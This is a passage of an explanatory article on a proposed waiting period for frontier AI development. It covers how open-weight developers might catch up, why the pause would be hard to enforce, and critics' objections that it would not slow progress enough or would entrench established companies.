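If developers of open-weight base models refused to join a waiting period, they would gain on the leaders. If they are four to seven months behind and the wait sets the leaders back two to three months, the gap could shrink to between one and five months. Open-weight models might not acquire a dangerous ability any sooner than they otherwise would, and would acquire it later if their developers depend on copying the leaders. But the leaders would discover the ability later, so defenders would have less warning before it spread.

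Enforcing the waiting period would also be harder with many owners. An evaluator inside a laboratory can check whether staff are using a new model to improve the next one, but nobody can easily check whether someone at home has set an agent to improve an open-weight model. Such efforts are tiny compared with a laboratory's, so missing them may not matter yet.

Some critics doubt that Amodei's plan would slow the leading laboratories enough. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI says nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI points out that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

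The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that a coordinated slowdown would protect Anthropic and other established companies, because newcomers couldn't afford to comply with the rules. This is a serious objection to private agreements, which would let competitors decide together how fast to improve their products. It is weaker against a public law limited to frontier training runs, since a newcomer that could pay for such a run could probably also pay for the evaluators. A slowdown would still be easier to coordinate among five developers of base models than among fifty, but hospitals and banks that want models with different faults need several independent base models to choose from.
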